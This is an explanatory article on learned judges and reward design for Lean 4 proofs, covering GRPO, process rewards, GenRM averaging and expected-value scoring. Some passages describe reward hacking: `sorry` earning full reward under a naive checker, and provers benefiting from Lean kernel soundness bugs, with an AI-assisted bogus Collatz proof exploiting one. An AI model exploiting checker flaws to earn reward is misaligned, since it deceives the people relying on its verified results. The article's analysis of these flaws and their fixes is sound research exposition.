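# Generative reward models for judging formal mathematical proofs

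## Background: proof checkers and reward models

A generative reward model is a language model that judges a piece of work by writing out its reasoning and then giving a verdict or a score. Developers use these scores to train other models and to choose among their answers. Mathematical proofs are unusual among the things such models judge, because an ordinary computer program can determine exactly whether a proof written in a suitable formal language is valid. Lean 4 is both one such language and the program that checks proofs written in it.

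### Goals and tactics

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code for a machine to check. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* explains that Lean's logic treats propositions as types and proofs as terms of those types. Similarly, 3 is a term of `Nat`, the type of natural numbers. Checking a proof then means checking that an expression has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function that takes a number isn't given text.

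Writing such terms by hand is laborious, so most Lean proofs consist of tactics, commands that build the term piece by piece. Here is a three-line example, adapted from *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*'s chapter *Tactics*:

```lean
theorem sandwich (s t : Prop) (hs : s) (ht : t) : s ∧ t ∧ s := by
  apply And.intro hs
  exact And.intro ht hs
```

The first line states the theorem. There are two propositions, `s` and `t`; `hs` is the assumption that `s` holds and `ht` the assumption that `t` holds; the claim, after the last colon, is "s and t and s". The word `by` opens the tactic proof. At that point the goal state, which lists the available hypotheses and the proposition still to prove, looks like this:

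```
s t : Prop
hs : s
ht : t
⊢ s ∧ t ∧ s
```

Everything after the symbol ⊢ still needs a proof. `And.intro` is the rule that makes a proof of "A and B" out of a proof of A and a proof of B. Lean reads the claim as "s, and (t and s)", so `apply And.intro hs` supplies the first half and leaves the other:

```
s t : Prop
hs : s
ht : t
⊢ t ∧ s
```

The last line gives a complete proof of `t ∧ s`, so no goals remain and the proof is finished. A bare `apply And.intro` would have left two goals, `s` and `t ∧ s`, for later tactics to close. Every tactic either fails, or succeeds and leaves zero or more new goals.

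For a failure, take a short invalid proof from Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, a collection of valid and invalid Lean proofs for testing judges:

```lean
theorem ex1 (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  rw [Nat.zero_add]
```

The tactic `rw` (rewrite) takes an equation, looks in the goal for something that matches its left-hand side, and replaces it with the right-hand side. `Nat.zero_add` is a library lemma stating that 0 + n = n. The goal has its zero on the other side of the plus sign. A human reader may not even notice the difference, but `rw` needs a match and `n + 0` does not match "0 plus something". In the wording of an error that a Lean user posted in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of the Lean community's discussions, the reply takes this form:

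```
Tactic `rewrite` failed: Did not find an occurrence of the pattern
  0 + ?n
in the target expression
  n + 0 = n

n : Nat
⊢ n + 0 = n
```

Here `?n` stands for any expression. The proof succeeds if `Nat.zero_add` is replaced with `Nat.add_zero`, the lemma that n + 0 = n.

An error like this shows where a proof failed, but not always why. Abramov (2025), in *Misleading error message on type mismatch*, described losing half an hour to a failed rewrite even though the pattern was plainly visible in the goal. The cause was a type mismatch, which the message did not mention. The general lemma `mul_sub` failed on natural numbers, while `Nat.mul_sub` worked.

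### The kernel, and `sorry`

Lean tactics are programs and can have bugs, but a bug in a tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message. It can't cause Lean to accept a false theorem, because tactics produce proof terms, which a separate component called the kernel checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the kernel as a small type checker for Lean's core logic. The official kernel is written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself. The kernel accepts a term if it has the type given by the theorem's statement and rejects it otherwise, with no intermediate grades.

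In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal, so that people can outline a long proof and fill in the parts later. It uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, including falsehoods. Lean gives only a warning for a file that contains `sorry`. Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, the page of a tool that passes code to Lean and returns the replies as structured data, shows the message "declaration uses 'sorry'" with the severity "warning". A training program that looked only for errors would give full reward for the single word `sorry`. "Lean accepts the proof" therefore has to mean that there are no errors and no `sorry`, either in the proof or in anything it relies on. The command `#print axioms` reveals hidden uses of `sorry` by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends.

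How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to trick the user or exploit a bug. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends the tool comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it with the kernel, and confirms that the theorem proved matches the one in a trusted file. The result still depends on the soundness of Lean's logic and the correctness of the kernel's code. Neither comparator nor the kernel can check whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it expresses what its author intended.

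Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics, instead of starting from bare axioms. A good part of writing a proof is finding the right lemma in the library and using it correctly. Researchers commonly test provers (language models that write formal proofs) on miniF2F, a set of 488 formalized competition problems ranging from American school contests to the International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, the prover receives a formal statement and has to write the proof.

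### What a reward model is for

A prover that attempts the same theorem many times will write different proofs. A reward model gives each attempt a numerical score. The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-N selection, which samples N attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the prover.

With Lean as the scorer, selecting a proof only requires checking all N attempts and keeping any that passes. Researchers therefore report pass@N, which *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) defines as the probability that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a prover with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 100 attempts. When a learned judge selects the proof instead, the prover must produce a valid proof and the judge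 must rank it first.

Reward models also serve in training. In reinforcement learning a model attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For a task such as writing a helpful reply, no exact test exists, and the score comes from a reward model that has itself learned from examples of human preferences. Where an exact test does exist, developers can do without the learned model, an arrangement that goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a theorem statement x and an attempted proof y, the reward is

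R(x, y) = 1 if Lean accepts y as a proof of x, otherwise 0.

A proof checker gives a score of 0 to a two-line proof with the wrong lemma, a two-hundred-line proof with one wrong lemma near the end, and an empty file.

To turn these zeros and ones into training, much recent work uses GRPO, group relative policy optimization. The prover makes a group of attempts at the same theorem (32 in the experiments of He and colleagues) and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group. For attempt i in a group of G, the advantage is

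A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where r_i is the attempt's reward and std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the probability of that attempt up, a negative one pushes it down. Suppose that two attempts out of eight pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each valid proof gets about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. If all eight pass, or none does, every advantage is zero and the prover learns nothing from that theorem. The method also limits how far one update can move the probability of an attempt, and penalizes drift away from a reference model. An older relative, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict what reward to expect; in GRPO the group's own average does that job.

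The rewards in the formula don't have to be zeros and ones, so a learned judge's score can replace R or be added to it.

### Scores, critiques and steps

A discriminative reward model outputs a number directly. Developers usually build one by attaching a small numerical layer, called the value head, to a language model's final hidden states, the internal values it would otherwise use to predict the next word. Others use a classifier that outputs the probability of "valid". A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary text output. It usually writes its reasoning about the proof, called a rationale, and then a verdict. A program extracts the score from that text or from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible verdicts. Some generative judges evaluate one proof at a time, while others compare two and pick the better one.

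The faulty proof of n + 0 = n makes the difference concrete. Lean returns the error shown earlier, which translates into a reward of 0. A discriminative reward model might return 0.04, and that would be its whole answer. A generative one might write:

> The goal is n + 0 = n. The rewrite fails because Nat.zero_add is the lemma 0 + n = n, and nothing in the goal has the form 0 + n. The proof needs Nat.add_zero. Verdict: invalid.

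This critique happens to be right. The same model could have written, just as fluently, that the proof is valid because adding zero never changes a number. That reason is true, and so is the theorem, but the verdict would be wrong because this proof fails. Only Lean's check establishes whether the proof is valid; the 0.04 and the critique are estimates.

Reward models also differ in how much of a solution each score covers. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, as does the exact reward R. A process reward model scores each step. Lean proofs divide naturally into steps because every tactic has a goal state before it and another after it. A step that looks sensible can be useless in the state where it occurs. In the first example above, `exact And.intro hs ht` would prove "s and t", which follows from the hypotheses, but the goal at that point is "t and s", so Lean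 would report a type mismatch.

Lean's response to a single tactic covers only part of what a process score should capture. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* gives an example in which the tactic `generalize 3 = x` replaces the 3 in the goal 2 + 3 = 5 with an arbitrary x. Lean raises no error, but no later tactic can prove the new goal, 2 + x = 5, because nothing is known about x. A good process reward model would immediately give that step a low score.

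Either kind of output can be combined with either kind of scoring. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan et al., 2026) describes Leibniz, a generative model that scores steps. Its input is a Lean goal state and a proposed piece of reasoning in ordinary language. It writes a critique and then gives three whole-number marks from 1 to 5: one for whether the mathematics is sound, one for whether the reasoning fits the current hypotheses and goal, and one for clarity. For example, a proposal to prove "s and t" when the goal is "t and s" could earn a high mark for soundness but a low one for fit.

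## Why use a learned judge where an exact checker exists

Lean already checks whether a proof is valid, and a model trained to predict Lean's result will sometimes be wrong. A learned judge is therefore worth using only if it provides something Lean doesn't. Researchers mention that it could give credit to proofs that nearly work, run faster, assess whether the theorem is the intended one, and judge the many proofs that nobody has written in Lean.

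### Credit for near misses

Ulusan and colleagues give the usual argument about credit: because near misses earn zero, a prover can't learn from problems it almost solves. How much this matters depends on how hard the problems are. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a formula for it, in work on Dafny, a programming language with its own automatic verifier. If each of K attempts passes independently with probability p, the group contains both passes and failures with probability

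1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

Under GRPO, the model learns only from such mixed groups. With groups of 32, a theorem that the prover proves in 10% of attempts gives a mixed group about 97% of the time. That falls to about 28% if the prover succeeds in 1% of attempts, and to 3% if it succeeds in 0.1%. Very easy theorems are equally uninformative, since one that the prover proves in 99% of attempts also gives a mixed group only about 28% of the time.

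Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* when they trained two existing provers further. For each prover, they kept only theorems it initially solved in between an eighth and a half of its attempts. That left 3,800 theorems for Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B and 1,700 for the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Ordinary success-or-failure training then raised the weaker prover's miniF2F score at 32 attempts per problem from 63.1% to 65.5%, but left the stronger prover's at 75.6%. The researchers suspect that a shortage of usable problems held the stronger model back.

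A judge that could rank 32 failed proofs by how close they came would let the prover learn from theorems it has never proved.

### Finer rewards from Lean itself

Lean's response to a failed proof contains more than the fact of failure, though, and some of the partial credit may be available without a learned judge. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, split each attempt into its tactics and used Lean's error log to score them:

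- If the whole proof passes, every tactic gets 1.
- If the proof fails, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05.
- The tactic with the first error, and every tactic after it, gets −0.1.

Tactics after the first error get the lower score even when Lean reports no errors in them, because a language model writes from left to right and so generated them as a continuation of a broken proof.

Kim and Yun turn these scores into a training signal by subtracting the fraction of the group's attempts that passed. They add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time.) The first token normally belongs to the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, and the choice of tactic determines much of what follows.

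Take a failed proof with five tactics and an error in the third, from a group of eight attempts. The formulas give these advantages:

| Place in the failed proof | Two of the eight attempts pass | None of the eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| First token of tactics 1 and 2 | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| First token of tactics 3, 4 and 5 | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| All other tokens | −0.58 | 0 |

When some attempts pass, the sound steps of a failed proof are scored only slightly higher than the faulty ones. When none pass, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but this method still penalizes the faulty part twice as strongly as the sound part. It therefore relieves the sparsity only through penalties, and the sound first half of a failed proof never earns a positive reward.

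The measured gains from tactic rewards are small. Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples. With both tactic rewards and the success-or-failure reward, its pass@64 on miniF2F rose from 56.7% to 59.2%, while GRPO with only the success-or-failure reward gained 1.2 points. The test half of miniF2F has 244 problems, so adding tactic rewards led to about three more solved problems. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, pass@64 stayed at about 19%, although pass@32 rose from 17.2% to 18.6%. A second prover, derived from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained 0.6 points on miniF2F at 64 attempts, compared with 0.2 for ordinary GRPO. Tactic rewards alone did almost nothing for STP-Lean, which ended at 56.8% on miniF2F.

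Locating the error may not have produced even these gains. In one control run, Kim and Yun gave every tactic of a failed proof the same penalty, which removes all information about where the proof went wrong. The prover still reached 58.7% on miniF2F at 64 attempts, and at 32 attempts it beat the full method, 57.7% to 57.1%. On ProofNet it did about a point worse than the full method. Differences of this size are close to the variation between evaluation runs, and some of the improvement on miniF2F may come from weighting the choice of tactic more heavily.

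Leanabell-Prover-V2 tested a reward based on counting goals. If a tactic starts with g_before open goals and leaves g_after, it scores

max(0, 1 − g_after / g_before).

A tactic that closes the only open goal scores 1, and one that reduces two open goals to one scores 0.5. A tactic that leaves the number of open goals unchanged or raises it scores 0. The Kimina-based prover reached 67.2% on miniF2F with this reward, slightly below the 68.4% it reached with a reward based only on success or failure.

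This experiment provides little evidence about sparse rewards, because the prover received the extra reward only for proofs that had already passed. Counting goals is also a crude measure of progress. A rewrite that sets up the final step scores 0, since there is one goal before it and one after. Splitting a claim into two manageable cases also scores 0, though it may be the main idea of the proof. Two other additions to the reward, one based on the number of tactics and one favoring powerful automatic tactics, gave 69.2% and 68.0%. None of the three additions changed the result by more than about three problems.

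Lean's output helped more when the prover received it. The 68.4% score comes from a setup that returns Lean's error messages to the prover, which then writes a second draft. The prover trained without this feedback scored 65.5%. The second drafts account for the whole difference, since the first drafts alone scored 64.7%. For the DeepSeek-based prover, feedback raised the score from 75.6% to 76.6%.

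None of these methods can detect whether an error-free step brings the proof closer to completion. Kim and Yun count a tactic as sound if Lean reports no error for it, even if it contributes nothing. The earlier example `generalize 3 = x`, which makes its goal unprovable, would get the milder penalty. They describe their rewards as a rough approximation to a better quantity, the probability that the proof so far can still be completed. Lean doesn't compute that probability, but a learned model can try to estimate it. A related model, LeanProgress, predicts how many steps a proof still needs (cited in Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*).

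The argument from sparse reward has therefore not been refuted, but it remains a hypothesis. Kim and Yun did not compare their rewards with a learned process reward model, because the large annotated datasets needed to train one for Lean didn't exist. Their results don't show whether a judge's estimates of progress would be accurate enough to beat Lean's cruder but error-free signals.

### Time, the statement, and ordinary language

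Checking also takes time. In the runs of Milikic and colleagues, Lean accounted for about 40% of each training step. When they raised the time limit for proofs that had timed out, most of those they could resolve were valid. A fast judge could be used to choose which proofs Lean checks first. Ji and colleagues intend the scores from their step-scoring model, Leibniz, for this purpose and not as a replacement for formal checking. This reason for using a learned judge depends on current engineering more than the others do, because it weakens whenever Lean gets faster.

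A learned judge may also help assess the theorem itself. Lean certifies only the statement as written. According to the Dafny work, an exact verifier therefore removes the learned reward model but moves the problem of reward design into the formal code. If the formal statement is too weak or wrong, a prover can earn full reward without proving the intended theorem. Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, requires more than a passing proof in Tau Ceti, the library of AI-written mathematics it runs. AI reviewers judge every contribution against published criteria before it can enter the library.

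Finally, most proofs aren't in Lean. Textbooks, research papers and most of the mathematics that chatbots write are in ordinary language, which no exact checker can read. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, uses a learned judge to train a prover that writes in ordinary language. Translating each proof into Lean would be an alternative, but the translation may fail or may produce a valid proof of a different theorem. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean only during training, to produce labels for a judge that reads only ordinary language. This last reason seems to be the strongest of the four, because making Lean faster or improving its error messages would not remove it.

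### Why a checkable domain suits a learned judge

The same checker that makes a judge partly redundant also makes it much easier to build.

The most obvious benefit of training a judge where an exact checker exists is that the checker can supply the labels. Milikic and colleagues trained their judges on 4.84 million Lean programs with verdicts from Lean. Expert annotators had to write critiques and assign scores for the Leibniz training set, which has about 1,800 records. Lean's labels don't depend on which annotator read the proof, and a developer who needs more can generate more proofs and check them with Lean.

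The goal state also makes Lean steps easier to judge. In an ordinary proof, a reader who meets "the claim now follows from the bound above" must work out which claim, which bound and which assumptions still hold, whereas Lean's goal state shows all three. One proof in Leanabell-Prover-V2 concerns the line y = −3x + 5 shifted down by 3 units. By the last step, the goal amounts to (−3x + 5) − 3 = −3x + 2, and the proposed tactic is `ring`, which proves algebraic identities. A judge can assess that step without reading the earlier ones. Ji and colleagues note that even a terse tactic with no explanation can be exactly right for its goal.

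Developers can also measure how often a learned judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with the exact checker's. Milikic and colleagues combined two learned models into a judge that agrees with Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs from provers whose output it hadn't seen in training. Their model also predicts goal states and error messages, which they could check against Lean's. If human grades were the standard instead, some of the disagreements would be the graders' mistakes, and nobody could say exactly how many.

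The last benefit is that Lean can recheck whatever the judge accepts. If the judge only chooses which proofs to check first, a wrong acceptance wastes one check and no invalid proof gets through. Wrong rejections do more harm, because a valid proof at the bottom of the list may never reach Lean. Milikic and colleagues simulated this on ProofNet, grouping the attempts at each problem and letting Lean check only one attempt per group. Their judge would be too unreliable to decide validity alone, but its ranking was still useful. Among groups that contained a valid proof, the ranking found one 57.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a random order.

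Lean provides exact labels only for validity, which it can already check without a learned judge. A judge of clarity or of a statement's faithfulness still needs grades written by humans or models.

Lean can help estimate progress on an unfinished proof if a prover tries to complete it many times and we count how many completions Lean accepts. According to LeanPRM, Math-Shepherd uses the same idea to estimate the quality of a step in an ordinary-language solution from the correctness of sampled continuations. Lean checks each completion exactly, but the resulting label is still an estimate, and it depends on the prover. A good step will look worthless if the prover is too weak to finish the proof from there.

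For ordinary-language proofs, most of these advantages disappear:

- **Labels** have to come from experts, from other models, or indirectly from Lean, as in LeanPRM.
- **The goal state** is gone, and the judge has to reconstruct the context from the text.
- **Error rates** are only as reliable as the human grades behind them.
- **Rechecking** is impossible without a faithful translation into Lean, so the judge's acceptance is usually final.

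The need for a learned judge is therefore greatest where it is hardest to train one and to find out how good it is.

### How exact is the checker?

All of this assumes that Lean accepts only valid proofs. In the summer of 2026 that assumption failed several times.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and free of `sorry`. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was bogus, but Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that implies every other and has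 no proof in a sound system.

The bug concerned inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. Such a definition is nested if the new type appears inside another one, as in a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle nesting, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its constructor fields mentioned, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the value the user had given for it. A user could derive `False` by giving an ill-typed expression as that value. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's underlying logic.

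An ordinary Lean file couldn't trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that processes source code catches the bad expression first. An attacker had to write a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and sends definitions directly to the kernel. But Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release that fixed the bug, acknowledges that the exploit worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's documentation recommends for untrusted proofs.

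The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug made the old version wrongly accept the expression that the official kernel skipped. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the report on Lean's kernel. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

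Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), released on August 21, fixed further ways to derive `False`, including one found with OpenAI's internal models. The then-current version of nanoda also accepted a bogus proof that used another of them. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described how a flaw in a string-cutting function outside the kernel let Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct.

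These failures differ from a learned judge's errors. Milikic and colleagues' judge misjudges about one in eight proofs from ordinary prover output. The bug behind the Collatz disproof required a deliberately malformed definition, and developers could identify the cause, fix it and recheck old proofs. A training program can also reject suspicious code in advance. Milikic and colleagues reject proofs that contain forbidden constructs and confirm that the theorem proved is the one they asked for. It is still fair to call the checker exact when it is used to label millions of competition proofs.

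That description is less reassuring when a prover is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof, because the prover would benefit from finding a bug. AI systems helped find several of the summer's bugs. Lean FRO's plans for September 2026 to February 2027 include a simple command for rechecking a project with several independent kernels. By late November, the official kernel in Lean 4.35.0 correctly rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean kernels, though such a test can include only mistakes that someone has thought of. The fastest kernel in the arena rechecked all of Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official one, so a second check can add little processor time.

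## How written reasoning becomes a score

Lean's verdict converts directly into a reward of 1 or 0. A generative judge produces a paragraph of text, but best-of-N selection and GRPO both need a number. The simplest solution is a program that finds the verdict at the end of the text and scores "valid" as 1 and "invalid" as 0. This discards information about the judge's confidence. If it labels 20 of 32 attempts valid, all 20 tie for first place, even if it was much more confident about some than others.

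The text records only which token the model chose, but the model's probabilities show the difference. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, used one of these probabilities as the score. Their judge, GenRM, reads solutions to math problems in ordinary language, and a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so these are not yet proofs. In its simplest form the judge reads a problem x, a solution y and the question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the next token is "Yes":

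r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I).

Training is ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of correct solutions followed by "Yes" and incorrect ones followed by "No". The loss is the usual cross-entropy for language models, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. For a correct solution, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

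As described so far, GenRM is almost a discriminative reward model. The discriminative model that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison maps the logit of a special token to a value between 0 and 1 and trains on the same kind of loss. Because GenRM answers in ordinary words, it can write other text before its answer.

In the version with reasoning, the prompt adds "Let's verify step by step", the judge samples a rationale v, and only then does it answer the question:

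r(x, y, v) = p(Yes | x, y, v, I).

The score now depends on the rationale v. With the same judge model and the same faulty proof of n + 0 = n, the probability of "Yes" might be 0.02 after a rationale that spots the wrong lemma and 0.97 after one that only confirms that the theorem is true.

### Averaging over rationales

GenRM's remedy is to sample K rationales and average:

r_K(x, y) = (1/K) · [p(Yes | x, y, v_1, I) + … + p(Yes | x, y, v_K, I)].

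Suppose three rationales lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.4, whereas a judge that stopped after the first would have returned 0.9. Zhang and colleagues use 32 rationales by default.

Averaging the probability of "Yes" across several rationales has been called majority voting, which is slightly misleading because the average can disagree with the majority. If three rationales give probabilities of 0.98, 0.45 and 0.45, two lean toward "No", but the average of 0.63 favors "Yes".

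The average score over K rationales estimates the mean score over all the rationales the judge might write, weighted by their probability. The random part of the error shrinks with the square root of K, so averaging 32 rationales makes it nearly six times smaller than with one. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the judge makes in almost every rationale. On grade-school problems, averaging just two rationales beat greedy decoding, which produces one fixed rationale by always choosing the most probable next token.

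A single rationale can be a misleading guide to GenRM's score, which is an average over many rationales. In one case, a solution to a problem about a line ended with y = 3x/2 − 23/2, where the last term should have been 13. GenRM, which had trained only on easier, grade-school problems, produced one rationale that redid the algebra, found the error and answered "No". Read alone, that rationale suggests that GenRM confidently rejected the solution. But the average score was 0.438, probably because many of the other rationales accepted the wrong answer. The discriminative model gave the same solution 0.827. Best-of-N selection would still not choose this solution over a correct one that scored higher than 0.438.

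Averaging takes a lot of computation, since 32 rationales for each of 32 attempts means 1,024 rationales for a single theorem. The probabilities after just one rationale tend not to show how unsure the judge was. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked existing language models to score responses from 1 to 9, with and without a brief explanation first, and measured how widely each model spread its probability over the nine scores. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, the average standard deviation, rescaled so that the whole range has length 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Once the model has written an argument for a score, it gives the other scores little probability. Most of the uncertainty then comes from which argument it happens to write, so measuring that uncertainty requires sampling several rationales.

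In 30 of 40 comparisons, these judges were more accurate when they wrote no explanation and Wang and colleagues used the average score. This result challenges the idea behind generative judging. A lack of training doesn't fully explain it, because one of the four models, Prometheus-2-7B, was built for judging and also did better without explanations in most of its comparisons. The effect isn't universal, though. GenRM's training included rationales, and writing them clearly improved its choice of solutions.

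### Learning to judge and to solve

Because GenRM's verdict is ordinary text, the same model can also learn to write solutions. Zhang and colleagues train on both tasks with the loss

L = L_judge + λ · L_solve,

where L_judge is the cross-entropy on rationales and verdicts, L_solve is the cross-entropy on correct solutions, and λ sets how much solving counts. They used λ = 1/4 for grade-school math and 1/3 for two string-manipulation tasks, such as sorting words. Some practice at solving improved judging on every task they tried, but too much made it worse. The benefit also ran the other way, as practice at judging made the model better at solving.

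For Lean, training data for L_solve would be easy to collect, because every proof that passes the checker is a correct solution. The rationales are harder to get. For grade-school math, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write them and kept those that reached the right verdict. This filter is weak, since a model that guesses will be right half the time, so they also showed Gemini a correct solution to help it find errors by comparison. They left that solution out of the judge's training input. The resulting judge was considerably better. Training on several rationales per solution also helped, perhaps because their errors differ and the model can't memorize any one of them.

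### One proof at a time, or two

GenRM is a pointwise judge, meaning it scores each solution separately, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. *J4R* (2025), a paper on training pairwise judges, argues that the second candidate gives the judge something to compare the first with. People also find it easier to compare two things than to give each an absolute score.

To choose among n proofs, a pointwise judge that writes k rationales for each proof needs n × k calls, or 1,024 for 32 proofs with 32 rationales each. A pairwise judge that makes one call per comparison needs n(n − 1)/2 calls to compare every pair of proofs, or 496 for 32 proofs. A knockout tournament reduces this to n − 1 calls, or 31.

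*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compares pointwise scores averaged over 32 judgments with all-pairs tournaments on proofs in ordinary language. The better method changed with the model and the set of problems. One of the two test sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem moved the result by more than three points. Using more than 32 judgments per proof brought no further gain.

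One method for large pools of proofs combines a knockout tournament with repeated scoring. The tournament reduces 256 proofs to 16, and the judge then scores each remaining proof 32 times. This takes 240 comparisons and 512 judgments, while scoring all 256 proofs 32 times each would take 8,192 judgments. In a small trial on one hard olympiad problem, the combined method picked a correct proof half the time, and the simpler tournament method never did.

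Pairwise judging is poorly suited to assessing validity because the judge names a winner even when both proofs are invalid. GRPO also needs a reward for each attempt, so wins have to be converted into scores, which takes many comparisons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training a model against a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training against a pointwise one on the same hardware. A pairwise judge's verdict may also change when the two proofs swap places.

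A pointwise judge can't have that last problem, but it can give two candidates the same score. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of judge on the same data. On a benchmark of responses with checkable answers, their pointwise judge with 8 billion parameters gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of pairs. Averaging the scores from several rationales reduced the ties.

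One pointwise judge was trained on pairs of responses labeled only by which was better. It scored each response separately, from 0 to 10, and received a reward of 1 if the better response got the higher score. This method would suit Lean well, because a valid and an invalid proof of the same theorem make a labeled pair, and nobody has to decide exactly what score the invalid proof deserves.

### Why "3.8" is a bad target

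The probability of "Yes" works as a score for a yes-or-no question, but annotators usually want a finer scale for grading proof steps. Ji and colleagues explain why having a judge write out a score, such as "Score: 3.8", works badly. They built Leibniz, their judge of proposed steps in Lean proofs, around Expected Value Alignment (EVA) instead.

A language model typically writes 3.8 as three tokens: "3", "." and "8". Cross-entropy treats them as three separate predictions and ignores numerical distance. If the annotator's score is 3.8, an answer of 4.0 gets the first token wrong, while 3.1 gets the first two right despite being further from the score. The probability of the first digit isn't a usable score either, because "3" covers everything from 3.0 to 3.9. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also differ in how they split numbers. One may split 3.85 into "3", "." and "85",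 and another into "3", ".", "8" and "5".

Using whole numbers avoids splitting a score across tokens, since each number from 1 to 5 is normally a single token. But 3.6 and 4.4 both round to 4, so a judge that has to choose between two steps with those scores can only choose at random.

Using only a model's most probable whole-number score can discard information about which response is better. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B score responses from 1 to 9 without explanations, the most probable scores tied in 35% of pairs. In those pairs, the probability-weighted average score favored the better response 69% of the time.

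### Expected Value Alignment

EVA lets the model write whole numbers and recovers the fractions from its probabilities. After its critique, Leibniz gives its three marks, for logic, fit and clarity, in JSON, a standard format for structured data. For the earlier proposal to prove "s and t" when the goal is "t and s", the marks might be:

```json
{
  "logic_score": 4,
  "align_score": 2,
  "clarity_score": 4
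}
```

For each mark, a program goes back to the point just before the model wrote the digit. It takes the logits z_1, …, z_5 of the five tokens "1" to "5", ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and applies softmax to these five:

P(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_5)].

The score is the expected value

E = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a score of 3 and 0.6 to a score of 4, the expected score is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.6. The training program receives this 3.6, although a person reading the output sees a 4.

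The formula ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which matters when the model gives some probability to a space or a quotation mark. If "3" has 30%, "4" has 45% and a space has 25%, the two marks total 75%, and dividing each by that total gives 0.4 and 0.6 again. But the formula always returns a score, even when the model was about to write something that isn't a mark.

Expected values also hide how the model spread its probability across the scores. A 3 can come from a model that put nearly all its probability on 3, rating the step mediocre, or from one that split it evenly between 1 and 5.

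During training, the annotators' fractional scores enter through a second loss. If R_k is the annotators' score on criterion k and E_k is the model's expected value, then

L_EVA = (1/3) · [(E_1 − R_1)² + (E_2 − R_2)² + (E_3 − R_3)²],

L_total = L_text + 0.5 · L_EVA.

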